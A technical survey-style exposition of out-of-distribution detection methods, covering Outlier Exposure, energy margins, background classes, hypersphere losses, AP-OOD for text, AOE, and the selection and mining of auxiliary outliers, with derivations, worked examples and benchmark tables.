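VOS, BootOOD and a GAN trained only on ID images all remain unsupervised, as long as the developer also avoids real outliers when choosing settings. A generator trained on images from the web is harder to classify. The developer handles no real outliers, but the generator was trained on a vast number of images outside the ID classes and may reproduce them. Using random pictures from such a generator as outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier is much like sampling 80 Million Tiny Images, which would make the detector semi-supervised. If the developer instead prompts the generator for house numbers and then tests on SVHN, the training outliers closely imitate the test outliers, so the detector is effectively supervised.

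Classifying a detector trained on generated outliers by the data its generator was trained on is more informative, because the source of the information matters more for judging a test score than whether the pictures are photographs. A strict reading of "no real outliers" would still allow these pictures, since they are artificial.

### Unsupervised detection in text

Text poses an extra problem for distance-based scores, because a language model represents a passage as a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). Detectors usually average the vectors and compute the Mahalanobis distance of the average. Hofmann and colleagues use a toy example to show how this can fail. Suppose every ID sequence has one token vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every outlier has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so the detector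 can't tell them apart.

Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with several weighted ones. For each of a set of learned vectors wⱼ, it weights every token vector zₛ in proportion to exp(β wⱼ·zₛ), so that tokens pointing in the direction of wⱼ count for more. It does the same for all tokens in the ID training data to obtain a reference point μⱼ. With z̄ⱼ for the weighted average of the new sequence, the distance is

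d² = Σⱼ (wⱼ·z̄ⱼ − wⱼ·μⱼ)²

Training makes this distance small for ID sequences, while a penalty keeps the vectors wⱼ from shrinking to zero. If β is 0, every token counts equally. If there are also as many vectors wⱼ as feature dimensions, the method reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on a model that summarises news articles from the XSUM dataset. The outliers were articles from other news sources, Reddit posts and casual dialogues. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, AP-OOD missed 4.67% of the outliers on average. The next best method, Deep SVDD, missed 27.84%. Deep SVDD did far better here than on CIFAR images, probably because it started from the features of a trained language model rather than from raw pixels. The broad text used to pretrain that model may have included material like the test outliers.

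Scoring by probability also worked poorly on text. Perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to its own summary, had an AUROC of only 41.7% on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

On English-to-French translation, AP-OOD reduced the average FPR95 only from 77.08% to 70.37%. It was the best method tested, but it still missed most outliers at the FPR95 threshold. Some of the outliers were themselves news text, and AP-OOD missed 94% of one such set.

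Hofmann and colleagues call these results unsupervised, but they chose β and the number of learned vectors by testing each option on auxiliary outliers. For summarisation, these outliers came from C4, a large collection of web text. AP-OOD is therefore semi-supervised under the definitions used here, even though they trained it only on ID data.

The paper also shows that performance depends heavily on β. With the other settings unchanged, the average FPR95 on summarisation inputs ranged from 4.0% to 25.4% across the five positive values tested. Even the worst of these is slightly better than Deep SVDD's 27.84%, so AP-OOD would probably still lead without the auxiliary outliers, but by much less.

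## How training on auxiliary outliers works

Training a classifier only on ID data does not discourage it from making confident predictions on inputs that belong to none of its classes. Outlier Exposure (OE) adds such inputs to the training data and trains the classifier to assign them equal probability for every class. Later methods train on the same kind of outliers with other losses. In theory these losses estimate slightly different quantities, but they produce detectors of similar quality when the rest of the training is the same.

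### The Outlier Exposure objective

Write f_k(x) for the probability that a classifier gives to class k, out of K classes. Hendrycks and colleagues train the classifier to minimise

E_ID[−log f_y(x)] + λ E_aux[−(1/K) Σₖ log f_k(x)]

Here E_ID is the average over ID images x with their labels y, and E_aux is the average over auxiliary outliers. The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the classifier's prediction. It reaches its minimum, log K, when every class gets a probability of 1/K, and it becomes large when any class gets a probability near zero. The weight λ sets how much the outliers count.

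Bitterwolf and colleagues, who built on the original training code, use batches of 128 ID images and 256 outliers. One training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw 128 labelled ID images and 256 auxiliary outliers.
2. Run all 384 images through the network to get their class probabilities.
3. Average the classification loss over the ID images and the uniform cross-entropy over the outliers, multiply the second average by λ, and add the two.
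4. Compute the gradient of this total and change the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier receives an image of a truck from the ID data and an image of a school bus from the auxiliary data. It assigns both images a probability of 0.91 for "truck" and 0.01 for each of the other nine classes. The truck's loss is −log 0.91 = 0.09, which is small. The bus's loss is 4.15, and the minimum possible is log 10 = 2.30.

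The derivative of the outlier loss with respect to the logit of class k is f_k − 1/K. For the bus, this is 0.91 − 0.10 = 0.81 for "truck" and 0.01 − 0.10 = −0.09 for every other class, so the step lowers the "truck" logit and raises the rest. For the real truck, the derivative for "truck" is 0.91 − 1 = −0.09, which raises that logit a little. Because both images pass through the same weights, the network can lower both losses only by using features that distinguish the bus from the truck. Without the outlier loss, little in training would lead a classifier with no "bus" class to learn such features.

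### The original design and its results

For most of their image experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues first trained an ordinary classifier, for 100 epochs (passes through the ID training set) in the case of CIFAR. They then fine-tuned a copy with the OE objective for 10 epochs, starting from a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.1. They set λ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text. To choose these values without using the test outliers, they made validation outliers from random noise and from altered ID images, for example by cutting an image into 16 squares and shuffling them.

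The table gives their 2018 results with MSP as the score, averaged over eight or nine sets of test outliers for each classifier. Outliers are the positive class, so FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly flagged as outliers.

| ID data | FPR95 before OE | FPR95 after OE | AUROC before OE | AUROC after OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
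| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

The averages cover both artificial noise and photographs, and results differ widely between test sets. OE also worked on text. Training a classifier of newsgroup posts with Wikipedia sentences as auxiliary outliers reduced its false alarm rate at 90% detection from 42.4% to 4.9%.

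Fine-tuning had almost no effect on ordinary classification, raising the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training from scratch with outliers gave a lower error rate (4.26%) and a lower FPR95 (6.15%) than fine-tuning, but it takes longer and sometimes needs more memory. It also does not always improve accuracy. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with different outliers, accuracy was 95.16% without OE and 95.06% with it.

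For a network trained this way, the uniform cross-entropy is a better score than MSP because it uses all K probabilities, which the OE target constrains, while MSP uses only the largest. A low cross-entropy indicates an outlier. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced MSP with this score, the FPR95 fell from 38.50% to 33.31% on CIFAR-100 and from 13.99% to 7.45% on Tiny ImageNet, with no further training.

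The same idea works for models that do not classify. PixelCNN++, the density model that assigned higher probability to house numbers than to its own training images, can also learn from auxiliary outliers. For an ID image x and an outlier x′, Hendrycks and colleagues use the loss

max(0, D + nll(x) − nll(x′))

where nll is the negative log-probability and D is the number of pixels. The loss is zero once the outlier is less probable than the ID image by at least one unit per pixel. After two epochs of fine-tuning, the AUROC on SVHN rose from 15.8% to 75.8%, and the average over eight test sets rose from 65.8% to 83.7%. Photographs from the web here take the place of the uniform noise that plain density scoring assumes, so the model has to learn what separates CIFAR-10 from other photographs.

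### Energy margins

Ordinary training leaves the overall level of the logits free. Liu and colleagues also proposed a version of their energy method that sets the level directly, using auxiliary outliers. It adds the following to the classification loss:

λ ( E_ID[max(0, E(x) − m_in)²] + E_aux[max(0, m_out − E(x))²] )

E(x) is the energy of image x, and the developer chooses the margins m_in and m_out, with m_in below m_out. An ID image with energy above m_in adds the square of the difference to the loss, as does an outlier with energy below m_out. With margins of −20 and −5, for example, an ID image at −22 adds nothing and one at −17 adds 9, while an outlier at −11 adds 36. The network can raise an outlier's energy without changing its class probabilities by lowering all its logits by the same amount.

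### A background class or a separate discriminator

A simpler option is to give the network K + 1 outputs, label every outlier as class K + 1, and train with ordinary cross-entropy. The extra class is usually called a background or reject class. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this method in 2018 and found it less competitive than the uniform target.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested a binary discriminator that shares its features with the classifier. The network again has K + 1 outputs, but the first K form an ordinary classifier, and the last one separately gives the probability d(x) that the input is ID. The training loss combines the classification loss on labelled ID images, −log d(x) on ID images, and −log(1 − d(x)) on outliers. The two tasks affect each other only through the shared layers.

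With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the discriminator that shared features with the classifier missed 19.6% of test outliers at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, compared with 23.5% for a discriminator trained as a separate network. The classifier's MSP also improved, missing 29.3% of outliers against 53.0% for an ordinary classifier. No loss term trained it to make uncertain predictions, so the outliers influenced it only through the shared features. On CIFAR-100, however, the classifier hardly improved (67.2% against 67.6%).

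The discriminator can also train on ID images without class labels, which OE and a background class can't use directly. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that shared training worked better than OE when only 10% of the ID images had labels.

### Hypersphere losses

Any method that trains a multi-class classifier needs class labels for at least some of the ID data. One-class methods need none, and neither do density models or a discriminator trained on its own. Deep SAD, an extension of Deep SVDD by Ruff and colleagues, trains a network φ to map ID data close to a fixed centre and known outliers away from it. Liznerski and colleagues derive a variant of Deep SAD from cross-entropy. They treat exp(−‖φ(x)‖²) as the probability that x is normal, which gives these losses:

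- for an ID input, ‖φ(x)‖²
- for an outlier, −log(1 − exp(−‖φ(x)‖²))

An outlier at a squared distance of 0.1 from the centre has a loss of 2.35, and one at a squared distance of 3 has a loss of 0.05. The loss therefore pushes nearby outliers strongly away from the centre and barely moves distant ones. Without any outliers, the loss reduces to Deep SVDD with the centre at zero. Liznerski and colleagues got better results by replacing the squared distance with a function that grows more slowly at large distances.

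A standard two-way classifier of normal data against outliers uses the same cross-entropy, but with a flat boundary instead of a compact region. Liznerski and colleagues found that deep networks trained this way did remarkably well on natural images, and mostly avoided the failure one might expect when the training outliers leave part of the space uncovered. The hypersphere loss was better with fewer than 32 training outliers, or when the outliers were uninformative. It also did better on simple image sets such as handwritten digits, where standard classifiers needed many outliers to perform well.

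### AP-OOD: from no auxiliary outliers to thousands

Hofmann and colleagues use the same form of loss for text. With N ID sequences, N′ auxiliary ones and the same squared distance d² as before, AP-OOD minimises

(1/(N + N′)) [ Σ_ID d² − λ Σ_aux log(1 − exp(−d²)) ]

At λ = 0, the outlier term disappears and the loss depends only on ID data. This unsupervised version also needs the penalty that keeps the learned vectors wⱼ from shrinking to zero. When there are auxiliary outliers and λ is above zero, the outlier term prevents this shrinkage, because it becomes infinite as the distances go to zero.

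Hofmann and colleagues varied the number of auxiliary examples and chose λ from 0.1, 1 and 10 by performance on held-out auxiliary data. The number of examples also acts as a weight. With 100,000 ID sequences, 10,000 auxiliary ones make up 9% of the terms in the loss, while ten make up 0.01%.

The table shows the average share of outliers that detectors miss on the inputs of a news-summarisation model, at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution (ID) inputs. The auxiliary examples are general web text.

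| Method | No auxiliary examples | 10,000 auxiliary examples |
|---|---|---|
| AP-OOD | 4.67% | 0.11% |
| Deep SVDD, extended to Deep SAD when outliers are available | 27.84% | 0.67% |
| Two-way classifier of ID against auxiliary text | not applicable | 0.97% |

Between these extremes, AUROC improved as the number of auxiliary examples grew. The gain came mostly from news articles, because even without auxiliary data AP-OOD missed almost none of the Reddit posts and casual dialogues. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the share it missed fell from 12.88% to 0.05%.

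AP-OOD outperformed Deep SVDD by 23 percentage points without auxiliary outliers, but outperformed Deep SAD by less than one point with 10,000 of them. A better way of combining token vectors therefore helps most when auxiliary outliers are scarce.

Auxiliary data helped less with English-to-French translation. With 100,000 auxiliary examples, the average share of out-of-distribution examples that AP-OOD missed using the model's outputs fell from 70.37% to 51.25%, but the share rose on medical text.

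### The scores behind the losses

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what a network would learn from each loss if it could fit its training data perfectly. Their results combine two probabilities. The first, p(i|x), is the probability that x is an ID input rather than an auxiliary outlier, which a perfect discriminator would output. The second, p(y|x,i), is the probability that an ID input x belongs to class y, which a perfect ordinary classifier would output.

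For OE, the derivation is short. Let p(x|i) and p(x|o) be the densities of the ID data and the auxiliary outliers. Since the objective gives outliers a weight of λ,

p(i|x) = p(x|i) / (p(x|i) + λ p(x|o))

When x appears as an ID input, its label is k with probability p(k|x,i). When it appears as an outlier, its target is 1/K for every class. The average loss for x is therefore proportional to

−Σₖ [ p(i|x) p(k|x,i) + (1 − p(i|x))/K ] log f_k(x)

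The weights in square brackets add up to one, and a cross-entropy is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the weights. The ideal OE classifier therefore predicts a mixture of the true class probabilities and the uniform distribution:

f_k(x) = p(i|x) p(k|x,i) + (1 − p(i|x))/K

MSP takes the largest of these probabilities, which gives the score

s3(x) = p(i|x) (max p(y|x,i) − 1/K) + 1/K

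With a background class, the ideal network predicts p(i|x) p(k|x,i) for each of the K real classes and 1 − p(i|x) for the background. A developer can then score an input in two ways. One minus the background probability gives

s1(x) = p(i|x)

and the largest probability among the real classes gives

s2(x) = p(i|x) max p(y|x,i)

When training uses energy margins, the ideal energy minimises p(i|x)(E − m_in)² + (1 − p(i|x))(E − m_out)². Setting the derivative to zero gives E = p(i|x) m_in + (1 − p(i|x)) m_out, which decreases linearly as p(i|x) rises and so ranks inputs in the same order as s1. The loss of Liznerski and colleagues also leads to s1, because it is a cross-entropy in which exp(−‖φ(x)‖²) represents the probability of being normal.

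| Training method | What the developer uses as the score | Equivalent ideal score |
|---|---|---|
| Binary discriminator | Its output | s1 |
| Energy margins | Negative energy | s1 |
| Hypersphere loss | Closeness to the centre | s1 |
| Background class | One minus the background probability | s1 |
| Background class | Largest probability among the real classes | s2 |
| Outlier Exposure | MSP | s3 |

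All three scores are high for ID inputs, unlike the OOD scores used so far. A developer who trains the discriminator and classifier can compute any of the three, because together the two models provide p(i|x) and p(y|x,i).

### A worked example with ten classes

If the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers, s1 is the best possible score. In the semi-supervised regime, they come from a different distribution, and a test outlier may look nothing like the auxiliary ones. The discriminator may then classify it as in-distribution.

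Suppose that K = 10 and that such an unfamiliar outlier has p(i|x) = 0.95, but the classifier gives its top class a probability of only 0.40. An ordinary ID image has p(i|x) = 0.90 because it resembles some auxiliary outliers, but the classifier gives its correct class a probability of 0.99.

| Score | Unfamiliar outlier | ID image | Which looks more like ID data |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | The outlier (wrong) |
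| s2 | 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.380 | 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891 | The ID image (right) |
| s3 | 0.95 × (0.40 − 0.10) + 0.10 = 0.385 | 0.90 × (0.99 − 0.10) + 0.10 = 0.901 | The ID image (right) |

Under s2 and s3, low classifier confidence makes an outlier more likely to be detected even when the discriminator misclassifies it as in-distribution. The main advantage of these two scores is that they depend less on the choice of training outliers.

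The classifier's low confidence can also be misleading. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin, with poker chips as the auxiliary outliers. One side of the coin shows a national design, and the other side is the same everywhere. Half the training photographs show the common side, so the best the classifier can do on them is give every country a probability of 1/K.

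OE trains the network towards a uniform output for a poker chip, and the labels already do the same, on average, for the common side of a coin. Telling the two apart therefore does not reduce the network's training loss. Suppose there are ten countries, and take a coin with p(i|x) = 0.99 and a top class probability of 0.10, and a chip with 0.01 and 0.50. Under s3, the coin scores 0.100 and the chip 0.104, so the chip is wrongly ranked as slightly more coin-like. The coin correctly scores higher under both s2 (0.099 against 0.005) and s1 (0.99 against 0.01).

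Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s2, with either a background class or a shared discriminator, as the safest choice for an unknown application. They leave open whether s2 is ever fundamentally worse than s3. The two scores differ by (1 − p(i|x))/K, where K is the number of classes, so the choice between them matters less as K grows. With 100 classes, the difference is at most 0.01.

Changing the weight λ changes every p(i|x) but not the order in which s1 ranks inputs. It can change the order under s2 and s3, because it alters how much the discriminator counts relative to the classifier. If λ is tiny, p(i|x) is close to 1 for almost every input, and s2 and s3 reduce to the confidence of an ordinary classifier.

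### How the methods compare when trained alike

These results describe ideal networks, and real ones may differ. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore trained the methods with the same network, schedule and auxiliary outliers, which were about 8.9 million photographs from the OpenImages collection. They tested on six or seven other sets of outliers. In the table, FPR95 is the average share of outliers missed when the detector accepts 95% of ID images.

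| Method | Ideal score | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier with MSP | none | 53.0% | 67.6% |
| Energy margins | s1 | 18.6% | 35.9% |
| Background class | s1 | 18.8% | 31.1% |
| Background class | s2 | 16.5% | 33.3% |
| Shared discriminator | s1 | 19.6% | 31.9% |
| Shared discriminator and classifier | s2 | 16.0% | 33.0% |
| Outlier Exposure | s3 | 15.2% | 35.0% |

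Every method that trained on outliers did far better than the ordinary classifier, but the ranking among them depended on the ID data. OE was the best of them on CIFAR-10 and the second worst on CIFAR-100, ahead of only energy margins. All methods received equal treatment except the energy-margin detector, which was fine-tuned for only 10 epochs.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also averaged the results over five combinations of ID data and auxiliary outliers, leaving out energy margins. The averages for OE, the background class and the shared discriminator, with every score tested, were between 18.4% and 19.6%, compared with 60.8% for the ordinary classifier. Using outliers therefore improved the average by more than 40 percentage points, while the choice of loss and score changed it by at most 1.2 points.

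This suggests that the weak result for a reject class in 2018 came from the training set-up or the choice of score rather than from the extra class itself. Showing that a new loss is an improvement therefore requires comparing it with other losses under identical training, with the same outliers.

The results still partly match the theory of the ideal scores, which implies that s1 should do better on familiar outliers and that s2, which adds the classifier's confidence, should do better on outliers that closely resemble the ID data. For the CIFAR-10 network with a background class, s1 missed 0.05% of new images from OpenImages, the source of the training outliers, compared with 1.65% for s2. On outliers from CIFAR-100, s1 missed 72.0% and s2 missed 55.2%.

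### The case against uniform targets

OE's uniform target assigns a school bus the same probability of being a truck, a dog or a cat. Wan, Jiang and colleagues (*AOE*, 2026) argue that this erases useful information about which ID classes an outlier resembles, an effect they call over-softening. Their method, Adaptive Confidence OE (AOE), replaces the uniform target with a softened copy of the network's own prediction.

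AOE softens a prediction by dividing the logits by a temperature T before applying the softmax. If the model assigns an image of a school bus logits of 4 for "truck", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "cat", the ordinary probabilities are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. With T = 4, they become 0.54, 0.26 and 0.20. The target is less confident than the prediction, but "truck" still has the highest probability.

AOE learns T during training and keeps it between 1 and 10. Write z for the logits of an outlier, σ for the softmax, U for the uniform distribution and A for a measure of mismatch between two distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the version that trains the network and the temperature together, the outlier term is

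α [ A(σ(z/T), U) + A(σ(z), σ(z/T)) ]

where α plays the part of λ in OE. The first part moves the softened prediction towards uniform, and the second moves the prediction towards its softened version. At test time, the detector ignores T.

Wan and colleagues support the argument with an upper bound on the separation Δ, the average confidence on ID inputs minus the average confidence on outliers. It depends on the gap between an input's two largest logits. Let μ_i be the average gap for ID inputs, let μ_o and v be the average and variance of the gap for outliers, and write a for (K − 1) exp(−μ_o). Then

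Δ ≤ 1/(1 + exp(−μ_i)) − 1/(1 + a) − a v/(2(1 + a)²) + R

where R stands for smaller terms. They interpret the third term as a penalty for shrinking the outliers' gap too far, but the formula does not bear this out. With ten classes and a variance of 1, the two subtracted terms add up to 0.575 at an average gap of 2, 0.321 at a gap of 1, and 0.145 at a gap of zero. Leaving R aside, the bound is therefore highest when the outlier predictions are uniform. This is what one would expect with MSP as the score, since MSP can't go below 1/K.

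AOE also has the same end point as OE on the training outliers, a uniform prediction. For any T above 1, only a uniform prediction is identical to its own softened version, so both parts of the outlier term reach zero only there. AOE makes gentler corrections than OE before reaching that point, which may do less damage to features that outliers share with ID classes. Only experiments can show whether this helps with new outliers.

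Wan and colleagues compared the two methods on OpenOOD v1.5, using the same auxiliary outliers for both. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The figures are again the share of outliers missed when the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

| ID data | Test outliers | OE | AOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 30.7% | 30.1% |
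| CIFAR-100 | Far-OOD | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near-OOD | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far-OOD | 35.2% | 33.1% |

AOE did better in all six comparisons, though usually by only one to three percentage points. Adding it to three other methods that train on outliers also lowered their average error on every benchmark. If AOE works because outliers resemble particular ID classes, it should help most on near-OOD data. It is therefore odd that AOE gained almost nothing on near-OOD data but a lot on far-OOD data for CIFAR-100.

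A control experiment raises the same doubt. Wan and colleagues also trained with random soft labels, which carry no information about what an outlier resembles. On far-OOD data for CIFAR-100, these labels cut the share of outliers missed from 54.8% to 50.2%, about half of AOE's gain. The results varied by several points between runs, so the exact proportion is uncertain. On far-OOD data for CIFAR-10, random soft labels did slightly worse than OE, with 14.0% missed, so the doubt applies less to AOE's advantage there.

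The same benchmark included a method that gives outliers their own class. On ImageNet-200, it missed 51.6% of near-OOD and 34.3% of far-OOD inputs, within about a point of both OE and AOE. T2FNorm, which changes the training procedure but uses no outliers, missed 55.7% of near-OOD inputs but only 25.3% of far-OOD inputs, fewer far-OOD misses than any method in the comparison that trained on auxiliary outliers.

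## Choosing the auxiliary outliers: CIFAR-10 and other datasets

The choice of auxiliary outliers can affect a detector far more than the choice of loss. In *DOS*, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained CIFAR-100 classifiers by Outlier Exposure (OE) with two auxiliary collections. The detector missed 47.1% of test outliers with one collection and 10.0% with the other. A developer can look for a better collection, or improve an existing one by selecting or mixing its images. In most experiments the variety of the outliers matters more than their number, although a few hundred random images can be enough for a narrow task.

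### Variety and size

Hendrycks and colleagues tried each CIFAR dataset as auxiliary data for the other. They report AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Their tests used one outlier for every five ID images, so random scores would give an AUPR of about 17%.

Training a CIFAR-100 classifier with CIFAR-10 as the outliers hardly improved out-of-distribution detection over training with no outliers. Another experiment used a CIFAR-10 classifier and varied the number of CIFAR-100 classes among the outliers.

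| Auxiliary outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier | Average AUPR |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 78.5% |
| 30 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.1% |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 85.3% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 90.5% |

Going beyond 50 classes barely helped. These figures don't separate variety from size, because each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so adding classes normally adds images. CIFAR-100 is also one of the usual test sets for this classifier. If the average still included it, part of the gain came from training on the tested classes.

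A second result strengthens the case for variety. When Hendrycks and colleagues used only 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, detection was almost as good as with the full dataset. CIFAR-10 also has 50,000 training images, but it is almost useless as a source of outliers because it shows only ten kinds of animal and vehicle, while a random sample from the web covers a vast range of subjects.

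Yao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*, varied the number of outlier images and the number of categories separately. Their outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier came from ImageNet-RC, a reduced-resolution version of ImageNet. The performance of every method they tested stayed fairly steady when they removed images but kept all 1,000 categories, and got clearly worse when they removed categories while holding the number of images at 10% of the collection.

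A likely reason is that a network can learn to recognise ten kinds of outlier individually, which teaches it little about an eleventh. With thousands of kinds, it is easier to learn features that the ID classes share and everything else lacks.

This also explains why noisy copies of ID images fail as outliers. A noisy picture of a truck still shows a truck, so the network can lower its outlier loss just by detecting the noise, and even a million such copies would teach it nothing else.

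### How close the outliers should be

Auxiliary outliers don't have to resemble the test outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with web photographs as outliers, then tested it on icons and emojis. The false alarm rate at 95% detection fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. For a film-review classifier, outliers from Project Gutenberg books worked about as well as sentences from Wikipedia, with an average AUROC of 90.1% against 89.3%.

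Resemblance to the ID data matters more. In the text experiments, detection improved significantly when Hendrycks and colleagues preprocessed the auxiliary text to look more like the ID text. Otherwise, a network can tell the two apart by superficial cues such as formatting, much as it can tell noisy images from clean ones.

However, giving the most difficult outliers more weight in training made the detector slightly worse at detecting noise, even though it improved on the hardest anomalies.

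Outliers can be very varied and still not help a network make the distinction that the test requires. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network to classify 365 types of scene, using the larger ImageNet collection as outliers. When the test outliers were 69 other types of scene, the false alarm rate at 95% detection was 87.3% before OE and 87.5% after. ImageNet mostly shows objects, so the network probably learned little from it about how types of scene differ.

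### When a few outliers are enough

Liznerski and colleagues found that some detectors need very few auxiliary images. On their main benchmark, they treat each of 30 ImageNet classes in turn as normal, use the other 29 as anomalies in the test, and average the results. A two-way classifier trained with about 256 random outliers did better than the best earlier method, which used no outliers and had an AUROC of 91.6%. With the full auxiliary collection, the classifier reached 97.7%.

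They got an average AUROC of 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes using a one-class method and only one outlier per class. But they found each outlier with an evolutionary algorithm that searched for the highest AUROC on the test data. A developer without access to the test outliers could not do this, and under the definitions used here the resulting detector is supervised. The result shows how much one outlier can help at best. When outliers were chosen at random, the one-class method needed about 32 to match its best single one. A bad choice can also do harm. With the worst outlier that the search found for each class, the two-way classifier's average AUROC was 26.3%.

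These results are compatible with those of Hendrycks and colleagues because the tasks differ. A CIFAR-100 detector has to accept 100 classes and reject everything else. A detector for a single normal class, such as airplanes, needs only features that distinguish airplanes from other images, and it can learn many of these from a few hundred random photographs.

Liznerski and colleagues also varied the number of CIFAR-100 classes used as training outliers when a single CIFAR-10 class was treated as normal. Performance rose with more classes, but one was enough for good results. A network trained to distinguish cars from beavers was competitive at detecting images that didn't show cars, even though the test contained no beavers.

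The advantage shrinks when the normal data are more diverse. When one class is the anomaly and all the others are normal, the detectors need more outliers to perform well.

Random photographs also fail when the anomalies are subtle, such as a scratch on a screw, because they contain little information about such defects. On MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of manufactured products with and without defects, the number of outliers made almost no difference. Even with the full ImageNet collection as outliers, the one-class method reached only about 70%, while a specialised method reached about 99%.

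A model with broad pretraining may need no outliers. Liznerski and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, to score each image by whether it matched a description of the normal class better than it matched the phrase "a photo of something". This reached an AUROC of 99.88% on the 30 ImageNet classes without further training, and fine-tuning with outliers added only 0.02 points. But on handwritten digits, fine-tuning with handwritten letters as outliers raised the AUROC from 59.0% to 96.0%.

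### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew it because it contains offensive material. In *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Lei, Ji and Liu (2025) instead used 300K Random Images, a cleaned subset of the dataset released by Hendrycks and colleagues. Other researchers have switched to ImageNet-RC or Tiny ImageNet.

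The choice of replacement affects how many outliers the detector misses. In the opening example, OE missed 47.1% of test outliers when trained with 300K Random Images and 10.0% when trained with ImageNet-RC. All miss rates in this section are measured with the detector set to accept 95% of ID images.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the small size of the first collection, but this is doubtful because Hendrycks and colleagues lost almost no performance by using 50,000 images. Repeating the images more often is also an unlikely explanation. If Hendrycks and colleagues kept their usual schedule, networks in both experiments saw each auxiliary image about 16 times on average.

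Another possible explanation for the improvement with ImageNet-RC is a shared low-level property, such as how the images were reduced in size, rather than better recognition of their content. With 300K Random Images, OE missed 45.7% and 48.6% of the outliers in two sets of resized scene photographs, but with ImageNet-RC it missed none in either set. A shared property can't be the whole explanation, though, because the average percentage missed in the other four sets also fell, from 47.1% to 15.0%.

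### Mining difficult outliers

Many random outliers stop being useful early in training because the network already handles them well. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, proposed selecting more informative ones, a step they call outlier mining. Their classifier has a background class for outliers. Before each epoch, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw 400,000 candidates at random from the auxiliary collection.
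2. Compute the probability that the current network gives to the background class for each candidate.
3. Sort the candidates from the lowest probability to the highest, so that those most easily mistaken for ID images come first.
4. Skip the first fraction q of the list and take the next 100,000 candidates.
5. Train for one epoch with these as the outliers.

ATOM also alters some of the outliers during training to make them harder to detect, which protects against deliberate attacks. A version without this feature is called NTOM. With the rest of the training unchanged, mining the training outliers instead of drawing them at random reduced the share of unaltered outliers that ATOM missed from 51.5% to 32.3% on CIFAR-100, and from 2.7% to 1.7% on CIFAR-10.

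The best value of q depended on the ID data. The table shows the share of outliers missed when 80 Million Tiny Images was the auxiliary dataset.

| q | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the hardest outliers) | 0.07% | 2.24% | 44.38% |
| 0.125 | 1.30% | 1.69% | 26.91% |
| 0.25 | 1.36% | 2.34% | 32.43% |
| 0.5 | 2.11% | 4.03% | 32.30% |
| 0.75 | 2.91% | 5.35% | 38.56% |

The hardest outliers were the most useful when the ID data were house numbers, but skipping some of them worked better for the CIFAR datasets, because 80 Million Tiny Images contains near-duplicates of CIFAR images. A near-duplicate of an ID truck looks like a very hard outlier, but training on it teaches the network to reject trucks. With ImageNet-RC, which has far fewer near-duplicates, skipping none of the hardest outliers (q = 0) was best for all three ID datasets.

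Chen and colleagues chose q using separate validation images from 80 Million Tiny Images, so they did not tune their reported result to the test outliers. For CIFAR-100 they chose q = 0.5, although 0.125 would have done better on the test.

They also analysed a simplified case mathematically. The ID data form a Gaussian cloud in d dimensions, and the detector accepts every point inside a ball around an estimated centre. The parameter γ measures the margin between the ID data and the outliers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, estimating the centre well enough takes about d/γ² ID examples without auxiliary data, and about d/γ⁴ with outliers that surround the cloud close to its edge. In 10,000 dimensions with γ² = 10, these outliers reduce the number of ID examples needed from about 1,000 to about 100.

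If most auxiliary examples lie far from the cloud and a few are really ID data, the distant examples don't help to choose between detectors, because good and bad ones alike reject them. The ID examples count against good detectors, which accept them. Mining solves both problems by keeping only examples at a moderate distance from a first estimate of the centre, much as ATOM does by skipping the first part of the list.

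However, the guarantee may require an enormous auxiliary collection, because the number of examples in the general theorem grows exponentially with γ⁴. With γ⁴ = 100, that number exceeds 10⁴³ even if the constant in the exponent is only 1. If the useful outliers surround the cloud evenly, about d/(ν²γ²) examples are enough, where ν is the share of useful outliers. With ν = 0.1, that is 100,000 examples.

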